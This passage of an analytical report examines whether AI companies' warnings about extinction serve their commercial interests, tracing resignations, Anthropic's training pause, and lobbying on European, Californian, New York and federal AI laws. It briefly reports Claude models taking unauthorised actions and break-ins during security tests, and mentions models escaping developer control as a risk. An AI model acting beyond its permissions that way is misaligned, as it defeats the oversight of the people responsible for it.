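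His former colleagues mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that employees worried more the more senior they were. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree".

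These statements count heavily against the theory that the labs invented the danger for investors. A senior scientist said Anthropic lacked a plan for its central problem while the company was preparing to sell shares, which is timing no adviser would have chosen. If Marks is right about seniority, the pattern is also the opposite of what deceit would produce, because the people who organise a fraud are the least likely to believe it. But one employee's remark is weaker evidence of that pattern than a survey would be.

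Goertzel offers the sceptical account. He found that Coxon was a fellow in 2021, before working on large language models, at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that has reportedly received grants from effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, though Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip". Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do public work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a believer who entered the labs to change them and timed his departure, rather than an ordinary programmer who became frightened.

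The biography is relevant, and most news reports would have been better with it. It shows that Coxon feared AI before he joined Anthropic, but not that anyone directed him. A scholarship four years earlier is weak evidence of a plan, and someone who already feared AI would naturally apply for one. Goertzel also has to explain why a movement that supposedly serves the labs would stage an attack on the lab closest to it, two months before a share sale expected to make the movement's charities rich.

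Coxon's career supports a different criticism. If Goertzel is right, effective altruist money helped a gifted mathematician who feared AI, and he then spent three years making AI more capable. This could have happened without anyone using effective altruism to disguise an investment. Whatever his warning achieves has to be weighed against that work.

His sacrifice was real but hard to measure. He gave up Anthropic shares that he had earned in only about four months at the company, and he still holds shares in OpenAI, which could gain if Anthropic lost customers or staff. Nobody has suggested that his OpenAI shares influenced him, and he attacked both companies.

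### A pause that investors liked

By then Anthropic had already paused some training after Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. OpenAI took similar steps. But according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), neither company was stopping, and OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

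On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its scaling policy. The Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that can improve itself. Eleven days later, Amodei announced a larger step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

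Anthropic delayed its main product although no law required it to and it did not know that its rivals would wait. This looked like the costly choice that critics had said the company would never make, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares jumped on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much harm. They may have thought that six weeks was too short to matter, or that a careful company was less likely to suffer a disaster or provoke a ban. The shares may also have risen for unrelated reasons.

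Amodei calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time. The pause did not come from the written policy, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December. Anthropic therefore paused after withdrawing its promise to do so, and it can end the pause whenever it likes. This counts somewhat against critics who thought the February rewrite had settled the matter, but it also shows how much now depends on the judgment of a few executives.

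Amodei had defended that judgment in October, after Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode asked what Anthropic really was. As Mowshowitz summarises the exchange, Calvin listed nine things that a cautious company might not have done. They included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, the February rewrite, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models. Anthropic had also told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration.

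Amodei answered with his own list of choices that had cost money, including strict biological filters, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon. He admitted several mistakes and described the computing deals as ordinary business. He conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz doubts that any of the choices was a scheme, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

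In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He presents this as a way to make competitors copy good behaviour, which he calls the "race to the top". In saying that safety practices attract staff, Anthropic's chief executive is also making a mild version of the investment claim. He adds that the method works best for the company in the lead, so a company that believes in it always has a reason to stay ahead.

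### How much a costly choice proves

A costly choice is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a cynical company would have chosen differently. Suppose that an observer begins undecided about a lab, and thinks that a sincere one would refuse the Pentagon's terms six times in ten and a cynical one only once in ten. After a refusal, the chance that the lab is sincere rises from 50 per cent to

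0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) = 86 per cent.

If the observer assumes that good publicity and loyal staff would have led a cynical lab to refuse four times in ten, the figure is only 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning shows why the Pentagon dispute is better evidence than the November pause. The threatened loss in the Pentagon dispute was large and the reward uncertain, while the shares went up in the case of the pause.

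The public also sees an unrepresentative set of choices, because companies announce their sacrifices but seldom their compromises, which usually come out through a lawsuit, a leak or a resignation. Anthropic's changelog is a partial exception, and the company deserves credit for giving outsiders a record they can use to criticise the policy.

Even a clear sacrifice would not settle whether the company makes the world safer. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI said the deal respected similar limits, but critics thought the wording allowed more. Anthropic lost a great deal by refusing, and its refusal may have changed little about what the military can do with AI. To judge the effect, we would need to know what OpenAI would have signed if Anthropic had not made the two limits famous.

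## What AI companies asked lawmakers for: the lobbying record

Companies publicise the laws they support, but not usually the clauses they want removed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for binding rules on advanced AI. Their letters, position papers and draft bills, some of which were leaked or released through records requests, show more clearly which rules they would accept.

### OpenAI and the European AI Act

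In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, which imposes heavy duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, including keeping detailed records and making sure that people can oversee the systems. Some lawmakers wanted to classify general-purpose models as high-risk too. OpenAI objected that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", and argued that the duties should fall on companies that put a model to a risky use. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments.

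The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left general-purpose models out of the high-risk class and gave their makers fewer duties. OpenAI got most of what it wanted, though far bigger companies lobbied for the same result and may have had more influence. That autumn the French start-up Mistral, which has no notable ties to effective altruism, pressed for still lighter rules with its government's support. The final Act came into force in August 2024. Makers of the largest models, generally those that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, must test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The reporting duty depends on an unclear definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. This may be one reason OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public software library.

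Strictly speaking, Altman's request to the Senate was compatible with his company's paper, because he wanted licences only for systems above some level of capability, and GPT-3 could not do much harm. But in Laufer and colleagues' model, a lab can gain from a law that regulates the uses of AI but not the underlying models, and OpenAI was asking for something close to that.

OpenAI's paper also described the company's existing safety precautions, such as a ban on generating pictures of particular people, and implied that they made the stricter classification unnecessary. This is good evidence for the claim that OpenAI tried to weaken the Act, but the precautions concerned everyday misuse and had little to do with extinction. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction, wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to effective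 altruism, were already on OpenAI's board, but this evidently did not prevent the lobbying.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, the first serious American attempt to regulate catastrophic risks from AI. Outside groups in California can sponsor a bill, which means they help draft it and campaign for it. The action fund of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety was one of SB 1047's sponsors.

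By the summer, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, a size no developer was then known to have reached. Each developer would have to write a safety plan, be able to shut its model down, hire outside auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

In July Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators dropped a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and stopped the attorney general from penalising a developer before any harm had occurred. In August legislators removed the division and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of it. Yew and Judge cite one of his letters on the bill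 as their example of a lab calling the science of testing immature.

OpenAI opposed even the amended version. It argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with dangers to national security. Meta feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. Google also opposed the bill. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs, including OpenAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, writing that it could give the public a false sense of security because it ignored smaller models and didn't consider whether a system operated in a risky setting.

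SB 1047 best fits the entrenchment claim in theory, because its requirements were hardest for open developers to meet. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed, so they stood to gain from the bill, yet both fought it. They may have judged that it would hurt them more than any harm to Meta would help them. Either way, the bill is hard to describe as something the labs requested. Musk is a possible exception, since his company xAI was competing with OpenAI, but xAI would have had to obey the same rules.

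OpenAI's opposition supports the claim that AI companies lobbied to weaken regulation. In 2023 it asked for a licensing system that would let the government refuse licences. In 2024 it opposed a state bill that required no licence, arguing that the law should be federal. Preferring a federal law is reasonable, but no comparable federal bill was close to passing.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is harder to judge. Its requests made the bill less burdensome for every developer, and it never fully endorsed the bill. But it broke with the rest of the industry by giving qualified approval while Newsom was deciding whether to sign. The weakest part of its position was its preference for penalties after harm had occurred. Lawsuits can deter a company from selling a faulty product, but they are a poor remedy for the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to prevent, because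 there may be no survivors to sue.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025 Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, which mostly required companies to publish what they were already doing. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

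Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In a reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says Anthropic played a key role when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. He adds that the company argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor". An earlier version of the bill required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Outsiders cannot easily check who wanted which clause, but Anthropic endorsed the bill publicly while it could still have failed.

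In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or an agreement with the federal government's AI testing centre. OpenAI had committed to both, so the proposal would have exempted it from any extra duty. The final law has a narrower provision that lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. OpenAI praised this as a step towards a national standard.

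The same month, OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin, whose organisation, Encode, co-sponsored SB 53. The company sought his private messages about the bill, among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding Encode, which had taken his side in his lawsuit against the company. Calvin denied any such funding and accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI's head of mission alignment said publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great". OpenAI did not obviously need Calvin's messages about a California safety law to find out whether Musk was funding Encode.

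New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for their models. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "overly broad" and worried about large fines for small companies. One of the bill's authors answered that this missed the point, because no small company spends $100 million on computing.

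Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and set the threshold at $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic then spoke well of the law and asked Congress for a national one.

Clark's concern for small firms can be read as evidence against the entrenchment claim. But his objection also fits the weakening claim, because it helped the case against a strict bill that would have bound Anthropic and exempted nearly all the firms he mentioned.

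Illinois has since passed a third law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three mainly concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared a wider set of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. This pattern is the best general evidence for the weakening claim in the American record. The labs' voluntary frameworks set the level of regulation that legislators could agree on. Still, the labs' practices are now duties that a state can enforce. When Anthropic loosened its own framework in February 2026, it could not loosen California's law.

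### Congress and the state laws

The larger companies have mostly asked Congress to override state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield AI companies from state laws if they voluntarily worked with it on testing. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", although he had asked the Senate to introduce AI licensing two years earlier.

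That month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. Amodei opposed the freeze in the New York Times and asked for a federal transparency law instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He thought such a law could later replace the states' own rules, so he objected only to preempting them without a substitute. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

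By 2026 Congress was considering pairing federal AI safety rules with preemption of state laws. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* explains that it would preempt only state laws aimed at the development of models, not their use, and only for three years. The draft's frontier rules applied only above a revenue threshold, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

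According to Trahan's office, the draft would also have overridden a California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Artists and writers use such summaries to find out whether a company has copied their work, a concern unrelated to extinction. This is relevant to the charge that a focus on catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harms, because a federal safety law could remove a protection people already have, even if its drafters care only about catastrophes.

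A revised version, the Frontier Act, followed on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals in June. OpenAI's included a stronger federal testing centre and national rules that would preempt state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal described preemption in much more detail than the tests and thresholds meant to replace the state laws. That imbalance would suit a company that mainly wanted to get rid of the state laws, though a short policy document may simply leave technical matters to regulators.

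Anthropic asked for more than transparency laws and export controls on chips, which Amodei wrote "are not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models, with fines that rise with a developer's worldwide revenue. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic also said that Congress should not preempt state laws unless the federal law was "at least as strong" as its own framework.

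These thresholds are evidence against entrenchment. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt, however powerful its model. Lawfare also notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for companies that are not at the frontier. But California had already adopted such an exemption before Anthropic suggested one. And a well-funded challenger with little revenue would still lose its exemption once it spent $1 billion on research, roughly when it might begin to threaten Anthropic.

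### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", the company's June proposal. The two texts allow an unusually direct comparison of what a company asked for in public and in private.

The draft let the government block a model, but only under narrow conditions. According to Politico's account, which Bot Mutiny summarises in *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the model had to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. California's SB 53 uses similar figures to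 define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft used them to determine when the government could intervene, which is much more favourable to a developer.

Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the Frontier Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

| Matter | Frontier Act | Anthropic's draft |
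|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards or obtain a licence | Certify themselves, and the Commerce Department can never set standards for them |
| Blocking a model under federal law | No special court procedure that Hashim describes | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, which gives its view no special weight |
| State frontier laws | Preempted, with exceptions such as child safety | The same, and states also could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |
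| Security, escaped models and automated AI research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

Anthropic's June framework had called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. The draft left that out and let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bullock pointed out that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Yew and Judge see the same conflict of interest in the credit rating agencies.

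The court procedure was also lopsided. Under the draft, judges would consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public might suffer if the model stayed available. Anthropic earned about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. By a rough calculation, banning a model that brought in half of that would cost the company $1 billion in about 22 days. The developer could prove that loss from its accounts, but the government would have to argue about an attack that had not happened.

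Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He believed it would probably make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model, because it took powers from the states and gave the federal government only a weak substitute. If he is right, the draft did not meet the condition for preemption that Anthropic had set four months earlier.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered within days. He wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, that a few had received the draft, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He admitted that the preemption clause was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised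 to rewrite part of the draft.

This draft is the strongest evidence that Anthropic has tried to weaken regulation, because the company had time to write a bill as strict as its public proposals and circulated a milder one. Mowshowitz argues that calling the draft incomplete is a weak defence, since anyone who circulates a bill is naming terms they would accept. Hashim thinks the clash with the Pentagon had left Anthropic afraid of giving officials more power over it. That is plausible, since a company the government has just punished has good reason to want a judge involved, and it is compatible with sincere concern about AI risk. But judicial review would protect a developer from arbitrary treatment even if the judge also had to consider the danger to the public, which the draft did not require.

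The draft offers little support for the idea that effective altruism provided cover. The draft's harshest critics came from AI safety, including Hashim, whose publication depends on funding from the movement's largest grantmaker. Anthropic gained a hearing in Congress by talking about safety, but this also gave critics a standard to hold the company to.

### Amodei's answer and his November proposals

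The draft was the ninth item on Calvin's list. In his reply, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and he cited the company's work on SB 53 and its support for export controls as evidence of its good faith. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI has stopped supporting those controls.

On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). This would explain why the draft differs so much from his essays. The admission is also awkward, because Anthropic has long justified competing at the frontier partly by the influence over lawmakers it would gain. If its chief executive did not read the bill, the ordinary caution of lawyers and lobbyists may have shaped it more than any plan did.

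Amodei's latest public requests are far stricter than the draft. On 30 November he set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
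2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models, and the government could block both public releases and internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

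The second principle reverses two features of the October draft: evaluators would need a licence, and the government could act on an "unacceptable risk" even if it is not imminent. Amodei still wants the reasonable part of the draft, a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.

The fourth and fifth principles would most restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic, but would not necessarily put it at much of a disadvantage to its rivals. One version of the speed limit is a waiting period before a new model can help to build its successor, and Anthropic already waits 14 days. Making this wait mandatory would mainly burden competitors that had been moving faster. A general limit on the pace of progress could also help whichever company leads when it begins, by making it harder for rivals to catch up. But such a limit would also reduce the growth that Anthropic's shareholders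 have paid for, and OpenAI is close enough behind to benefit as much.

Amodei's proposals on China fit the entrenchment claim better. He wants to stop China from buying advanced chips or renting them remotely, and to crack down on distillation, which means training a new model on a better model's answers. These measures would hurt Chinese developers, whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's. That gives Anthropic the commercial interest David Sacks described, but many people with no financial stake in the company support the same controls on national security grounds.

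The new proposals are unlikely to become law soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says they met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Trump could veto anything they pass. A cynic could say that a company risks nothing by proposing strict rules that have no chance of passing. Anthropic's lobbying will be better evidence of its intentions if a bill that grants similar powers comes close to passing, because its lobbyists will then have to decide which clauses to defend.

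### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies' owners and executives also tried to influence which lawmakers were elected, mainly through super PACs. These groups can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimated in September that AI companies and a few wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits before the midterms.

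The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. Press reports often call the network OpenAI's, including *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) is more exact and attributes the money to the company's president and investors.

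A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $40 million on the condition that the money not go towards elections. But if the gift pays for research and advertising about policy, the nonprofit can save other donors' money for candidates. Amodei separately gave the network $1 million of his own.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which would be 42 per cent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher,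 who had also campaigned on AI safety. The race may still have frightened other legislators away from writing AI bills.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending on a close race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. It had also moved more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)). By Stan's account, AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

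The advertisements relied on issues other than AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Donors who wanted weak AI laws evidently thought they could get them without mentioning AI or extinction.

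The largest known effort to block state AI laws owed nothing to effective altruism, which counts against the strongest version of the weakening claim. Andreessen openly despises the movement, and Leading the Future spent its money opposing the kind of law that safety campaigners want. Brockman is harder to place because he helps run a company that warns about superintelligence and also pays for a campaign against states that try to regulate it. His donations are better evidence of OpenAI's interests than its warnings are, although he made them himself, not through the company.

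### What disclosed lobbying adds

Federal law also requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic's spending almost tripled to $3.53 million (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the following three months, the most of any large technology company and more than the two labs' combined $5.75 million over the previous six.

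The increase continued after the summer. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year before. Public First's spending shows that a campaigner quoted in the piece is exaggerating when he says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

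These totals mostly show that the two labs with the closest historical links to effective altruism have become important lobbies, but still lobby on a smaller scale than the older technology companies. The totals do not show what lobbyists asked for. Anthropic's lobbyists had to handle its dispute with the Pentagon as well as AI bills, and all the companies care about chips and data centres.

### The record company by company

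The table compares the main requests with the predictions of the weakening and entrenchment claims. Ties to effective altruism include people, donors, and DeepMind's links to the older circle.

| Company | Ties | Weakening claim | Entrenchment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strongest: founders, first investors and early staff | Mixed. It softened SB 1047 and circulated a weak federal draft, but backed SB 53 and opposed the ten-year freeze | Weak at home, because it proposes exemptions for smaller developers. Its China proposals would burden foreign rivals |
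| OpenAI | Moderate: an early grant, some staff, and two directors until 2023 | Strong. It resisted high-risk status in Europe, opposed SB 1047 and asked for preemption | Weak. It asked for licences in 2023 but later opposed government approval |
| Google | Slight: DeepMind's early contacts | Fairly strong. It sought lighter European duties, opposed SB 1047 and reportedly supported the freeze | Very little evidence |
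| Meta | None of note | Strong. It opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code of practice | Against. It gave models away and said strict rules would harm open developers |

Anthropic, the company with the strongest ties to effective altruism, has asked for more binding law than the other three. If the movement mainly served to keep regulation away, Anthropic should have been the most hostile to regulation. Meta did not need the movement to lobby against SB 1047. This record is evidence against the idea that effective altruism made companies better at avoiding rules. Anthropic's reputation may still have made its milder requests more persuasive. Legislators adopted several of its amendments to SB 1047, and they might have dismissed the same ones from Meta.

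Four companies are too few to show that ties to effective altruism caused the difference in their support for regulation. Even if the ties had no influence, there would be a one-in-four chance that the company with the most ties would also be the most favourable to regulation. Counting each bill as a separate test adds little evidence, because a company usually has the same interests and lobbyists from one bill to the next.

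Other differences could explain Anthropic's position. It sells mainly to businesses, which may value a supplier that supports safety rules, and it has no open models to protect. Its staff also expect it to support regulation. Musk's support for SB 1047 suggests that fear of extinction may matter more than belonging to the effective altruism movement, though he also had an interest in restraining a rival.

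Anthropic's requests have also changed faster than its ties to the movement could have. Between June and November 2026, it published a strict framework, circulated a much weaker bill and then proposed rules stricter than either. It proposed the stricter rules after six weeks of public criticism from safety campaigners and an election in which voters turned against the party that had blocked AI laws.

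## Policy staff and campaigns funded by effective altruist donors

Effective altruism could have reached lawmakers through its donors as well as through company lobbying. These donors pay for policy staff, think-tank research and campaign groups, usually without a lab taking part. Their money can put a subject on the agenda, change the wording of a law, or benefit a company. A donor could get senators to talk about extinction without earning OpenAI any money, but critics often treat influence over the agenda as proof of service to a company.

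### How a Horizon fellowship works

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to set up. Three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one of these fellows. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just unveiled plans for AI licences. Politico wrote that critics feared the fellows would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". Lazzaro (2023) summarises Politico's findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

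Horizon trains its fellows part-time for about ten weeks in how Washington works, then introduces them to offices that might want them. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays the salary and the office directs the work. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the 2027 salaries as $130,000 for fellows, $78,000 for junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade. Federal agencies can take on fellows under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to the government while still paying them.

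Horizon therefore influences which experts are available but not what they do once placed. That selection still matters, because a legislator with a small staff and no engineer will probably rely on an expert the office doesn't have to pay. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions, works independently of its donors, and refuses money from anyone who hopes to buy a particular policy. Horizon also says it does not screen applicants for their views. Applicants may still lean towards the movement's views, since its website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "global catastrophic risks", though university careers offices advertise the programme too.

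Horizon describes its donors as numerous and ideologically varied. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists 11 grantmakers that gave Horizon $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million, or 47 per cent, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on other people's gifts and do not have to name the donors. The filings are consistent with Horizon's description, but they cannot show how many people contributed to that $14 million.

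Horizon lists its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published its grants, so Lazzaro goes too far in calling the influence covert. The government keeps worse records. Its auditors told Congress in 2022 that the federal personnel office did not know how often agencies borrowed staff this way, as Axios reported when Senator Ted Cruz began an inquiry in 2024. Horizon has had little more than 100 fellows in total, while the National Science Foundation alone sought money for 1,630 such posts, according to a letter from Cruz that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.

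Donors outside the movement have used the same method. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Eric Schmidt, who was heavily invested in AI companies, indirectly paid staff in President Biden's science office through his philanthropy. The conflict of interest is at least as clear in his case, which was unrelated to extinction risk.

### What the fellows worked on

Of the fellows' placements, the one in Blumenthal's office looks most like service to a company. Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023, and by September a former OpenAI employee was working for Blumenthal, who proposed licensing with the Republican Josh Hawley. But Congress did not pass a licensing law, and the proposal would also have let people sue AI companies for breaches of privacy and civil rights. Altman had not asked for that, and it covers the kind of present harm that critics expected the fellows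 to push aside.

Schumer and his three colleagues published their plan in May 2024. It urged Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation and proposed few binding rules. Any of their fellows who had hoped for strict laws against catastrophe had little success. The plan also disappointed people who wanted action on discrimination, as the critics had predicted. But Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and it would probably have left technology companies alone without the fellows' influence.

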